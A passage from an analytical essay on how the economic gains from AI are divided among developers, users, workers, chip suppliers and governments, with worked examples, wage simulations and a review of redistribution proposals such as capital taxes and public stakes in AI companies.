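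The 2.2% covers only profit beyond a normal return on the money invested in research, so innovators also recovered their costs. It is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody owns. Drug companies can therefore capture up to 20% of a drug's value without contradicting the 2.2% average.

An AI developer might keep a larger share at first but lose it faster. Chinese developers are only about six to seven months behind American ones, and many of them let anyone download their models. If a developer keeps half of a new model's value at launch but its advantage halves every six months, the same formula gives it 2.4% of the total. If its advantage eroded by 20% a year instead, it would end up with 13%. The developer's share therefore depends heavily on how long its lead lasts, and the lead could outlast the technical advantage if customers have built their software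 around one company's model.

People pay for AI, but developers have kept little of the revenue as profit so far. OpenAI has reportedly made heavy losses even as its revenue grew. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* reports that Anthropic announced a profitable second quarter, which many industry watchers attribute to careful accounting before its share sale. Developers spend much of the money on computers and electricity. Some of that spending is an investment in future models, so developers could still earn large profits later despite today's losses.

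Users seem to be doing well. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while the main developers took in about $7 billion of revenue from Americans. The estimate rests on what people said they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, and such answers are unreliable. Even if the true surplus were a quarter as large, it would be more than three times the revenue.

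Investors appear to expect developers to do better than past innovators. Prospect reports that seven big technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022. If OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth $1 trillion purely because of future extra profits, and those profits were 2.2% of the value they created, they would have to create $91 trillion of value, nearly a year of world output. Investors had similar expectations for internet companies in the late 1990s. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in those companies' stock prices made sense only if they could keep most of the value of their innovations. If they kept 7%, their market value should have risen by about $410 billion instead of nearly $6 trillion.

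### One hundred dollars of value

Suppose an AI system does $110 of useful work a day for an insurer and uses up $10 of electricity, equipment and labour, so the gain is $100. At first no other insurer has it. The insurer pays the developer $40, and the developer pays $25 of that to suppliers of chips, power and data centres, who keep $15 as profit. The insurer also pays the staff who use the system an extra $10. The government taxes all the extra profits and wages at 20%.

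A few years later, several developers sell similar systems and every insurer has one. The price of the AI has fallen to $20, which leaves the developer and its suppliers $5 of profit each. To keep its customers, the insurer has cut its premiums by $70.

| Who gains, after tax | At first | After rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's customers | $0 | $70 |
| Insurer's owners | $48 | $8 |
| Insurer's staff | $8 | $8 |
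| Developer | $12 | $4 |
| Suppliers of chips and power | $12 | $4 |
| Government | $20 | $6 |

Competition moves most of the gain to customers, but it also cuts the government's revenue by 70%, because customers don't pay income tax on what they save from lower insurance premiums. A sales tax would recover some of the lost revenue when customers spend those savings. Governments that plan to fund income support by taxing AI profits could therefore have much less to tax than they would expect from the size of the gains.

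Suppliers can keep more of the gains while chips are scarce. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) expect computing equipment to earn very high returns for a time, possibly a long time. Once companies have built enough of it, they expect it to earn no more than other capital.

The example assumes that nobody loses a job. If the insurer also dismissed a clerk whose next job was less productive and so paid $30 a day less, the total gain would fall to $70. Workers as a group would lose $20 before tax.

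### Wages when machines do most of the work

Wages can rise while machines take over most tasks, as long as the remaining human tasks stay scarce. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so a machine that helps with it makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

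Korinek and Suh study this for the whole economy. In their model, a machine and a worker get the same amount done on any task that machines can do, and all other tasks need people. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers and A is the general level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. Putting in Korinek and Suh's starting values, with output and wages set to 100, gives:

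| Tasks done by machines | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | as at the start | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 82% | as at the start | 131 | 36 | 18% |
| 82% | doubled | 222 | 103 | 30% |
| 82% | tripled | 290 | 174 | 39% |
| 100% | tripled | 346 | 36 | 7% |

If machines take over more tasks but the stock of machines doesn't grow, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and wages fall by almost two-thirds. If that stock doubles, wages recover, and if it triples, they rise by 74%. In both cases the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) still ends up far below its starting level. Once machines can do everything, a worker is worth no more than one machine, however many machines there are. Wages would then rise only if technology in general improved, which Korinek and Suh think automated research could achieve.

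Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sees the high value of labour since the Industrial Revolution as a historical exception. Previously, land was scarce and most people earned just enough to survive. Labour then became the scarce input, and wages in rich countries rose about 20-fold. If machines can replace workers everywhere, labour will lose that special position.

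How soon wages fall depends on the pace of automation. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise roughly in line with output. If machines take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse here too, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

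The fourth simulation is the closest to controllable, moderately superhuman AI, which would do much office work but still leave many tasks to people. Its timing is only illustrative, because Korinek and Suh chose the speed of the burst, but it shows that a temporary fall in wages could last long enough to ruin people who have no savings. The outlook is worse if a fixed resource such as minerals or land limits growth. If that resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual simulation.

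Societies could reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest. If there are enough of these "nostalgic" jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything.

### Who owns the machines

As the labour share falls, incomes depend more on who owns capital. In the December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that full automation would make inequality extreme. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for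 income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing after that, because rich people save more and can buy into private companies that small investors cannot. Those companies hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Historically, accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which limited the gap. This would no longer happen once machines could operate without workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality.

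Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share is plausible but a share of 100% is an extreme case. It would require either that people be worse than machines at every task, even relative to their other abilities, or that capital keep growing forever. Capital grows only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes machines obsolete sooner. A $100,000 robot that loses 10% of its value a year has to earn $15,000 a year to give its owner a 5% return. If better robots make it lose 40% a year, it has to earn $45,000.

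Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as labour matters. In the wage table, if a tax meant that the capital stock doubled instead of tripling, wages would be 103 instead of 174. The government would have to give workers about 30% of all capital income to make up the difference.

Albrecht's objection is more relevant to AI that leaves many tasks to people. But a falling labour share can cause serious trouble before it reaches zero. If it fell from 66% to 30%, total output would have to more than double for a family living on wages to keep the same income.

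### Countries that import their AI

Countries without AI developers or chip makers can still gain from using AI. If the insurer in the example buys its AI from abroad, $30 of the $100 goes to foreign companies and their governments at first, but only $10 does after rivals catch up. Importing countries therefore have even more reason than others to want competition among developers.

Poor countries also have more to lose. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank's customers pay less and the Philippines loses the wages. In an IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues estimated that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They found that better preparation and access in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report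 2025* found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40% of the world's corporate research spending.

In the long run, poor countries could lose their main way of catching up. They have grown by importing machines and know-how that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel point out that this works only while machines need workers. Natural resources would not make up for the loss, because they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

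National redistribution doesn't help countries that import AI, since an American dividend would go to Americans. Those countries could charge AI companies according to their local sales, which would bring in some revenue wherever the companies are based. A poor country with few sales would raise little, though, and the companies might pass the charge on to local users.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

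Competition can pass gains on to users only if developers sell what they build. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

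Holding back a dangerous model may well be right, but it changes who benefits. Suppose a model can find a drug that would earn $1 billion in profit. A developer that sells access to ten competing drug companies might receive $50 million in fees. If it withholds the model and finds the drug itself, it can keep the whole profit. Patients get the drug either way, but withholding the model prevents rival researchers from using it on other diseases. A developer can also use a secret model to build the next one, which lengthens its lead and so raises its share of the value.

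Rivals normally limit this advantage by releasing something similar within months. That may change if they hold back their own models, either for the same safety reasons or because a law requires it. Developers could then offer restricted access, as OpenAI does with its biology model. Restricted access tends to favour large institutions that the developer already knows, so the approval rules would need to allow a small hospital or a laboratory in a poor country to qualify.

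Restricting access also conflicts with OpenAI's own stated aims. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April policy paper describes access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) presents, as an unlikely worst case, a future in which a few American and Chinese companies could cut off whole countries from AI systems they depend on. That is less likely if good open models remain available, since a country can run those on its own computers.

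### Low prices or better projects

Competition gives users cheaper AI but can lead too many developers to pursue the same projects. A dominant developer might build something its rivals would have neglected, but only if the project earned enough money, and a system that monitors epidemics usually would not earn enough.

Market power is also an expensive way to fund such a project. In the insurance example, suppose insurers compete but one developer dominates, so the price of AI stays at $40 instead of falling to $20. Customers pay $20 more, of which $10 goes to the developer and $10 to its suppliers. The developer can spend its $10 on anything. A government could pay $10 directly for the neglected project and leave the price of AI at $20.

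Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool, particularly if the cost of training keeps new companies out. Competition policy works best alongside separate funding for valuable but unprofitable projects, because a regulator can stop a merger but cannot make a developer build a system for monitoring outbreaks.

### Taxes and income support

Redistribution can in principle leave everyone better off, because AI raises total output. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows that a tax on workers whose wages AI raises can compensate the workers it replaces and still leave both groups better off. This result applies best to a world where people still do many of the tasks, since the winners then include skilled workers as well as owners.

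If capital earns most of the income, governments will have to tax capital or own some of it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals. The effect of a universal basic income on inequality depends mostly on who pays for it. The payment also has to grow with the economy. If output per person grows by 10% a year, a fixed payment loses 61% of its value relative to average income in ten years.

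Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in companies instead of cash. It can have the same immediate effect as a tax. Suppose one person earns $100 from capital and another earns nothing. A 40% tax, shared equally, leaves them with $80 and $20. If the public owns 40% of the capital and shares the income equally, the result is the same. But public ownership grows automatically with the capital stock, and Growiec and colleagues expect it to be harder for owners to avoid than a tax. People must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would gradually become concentrated again.

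Another proposal is a token tax, charged on each piece of text an AI model processes. Growiec and colleagues find that it could reduce inequality in the short run but would eventually raise very little. Software is cheap to copy, so in the long run most of the income would go to the owners of the chips and robots that run it. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) gives a different reason to tax AI. In its model, the tax becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

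Any tax on capital can lead owners to invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make moving investment easier. If capital grows by 5% a year and owners put all new investment in a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. At 100% growth, this takes less than a year. Owners can't move land, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn.

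### Public shares in AI companies

OpenAI has proposed several of these measures itself in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and invites others to change them. Fortune (2026) quotes passages on higher taxes on corporate income, top earners' capital gains and possibly automated labour. The paper also suggests a public wealth fund. Fortune reported that many readers doubted the company's motives, and some critics called the ideas a cover for avoiding regulation. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* shares some of this suspicion but considers the paper more ambitious than anything governments have produced.

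In June 2026 the idea of a public fund gained support from both the American left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to hand over half of their shares in a one-time transfer, arguing that they built their models from humanity's collective knowledge (Financial Express, *50% tax on AI companies?*). President Trump also wants the public to own a part. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reports that people in the industry have discussed stakes of 1 to 5%, and that supporters hope public ownership will make AI more popular. OpenAI would donate shares under its version of the plan, while Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

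These proposals differ greatly in size. The table assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth $1 trillion, that there are 340 million Americans, and that a fund can pay out 4% a year.

| Fund | Total | Per person | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $20 billion | $59 | $2 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion | $294 | $12 |
| Sanders's plan | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
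| Norway's oil fund | over $2 trillion | over $390,000 | over $15,600 |

A small stake would therefore do almost nothing for someone who lost a job to AI. Even Sanders's plan would pay less than $70 a month unless the companies became far more valuable. The $7 trillion figure comes from Sanders's office, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a blog post that opposes the idea. Cameron objects that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind funds like Norway's. Oil stays in the ground whatever the government does, but an AI company's value depends on continued investment, and investors who have lost half their shares once may fear losing more. Norway's fund also spreads its money across thousands of companies, while an AI fund would tie the public's savings to a single industry.

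Economists have also warned that a government in deficit would have to borrow to buy shares, Prospect reports. This doesn't apply to shares that companies donate or hand over. A more lasting problem is that a government that owns part of a developer gains when the developer charges high prices. If it owned half of the shares, it would receive 50 cents of each extra dollar of profit and might become less willing to enforce competition law. A fund with small stakes across the whole stock market would weaken this conflict of interest and also collect some of the gains of firms that use AI.

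Voluntary pledges avoid taking anyone's property, but they depend on the people who make them. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The founders would choose who receives that money. A company can also change its promise. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and reserved anything beyond that for its non-profit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received an ordinary stake instead.
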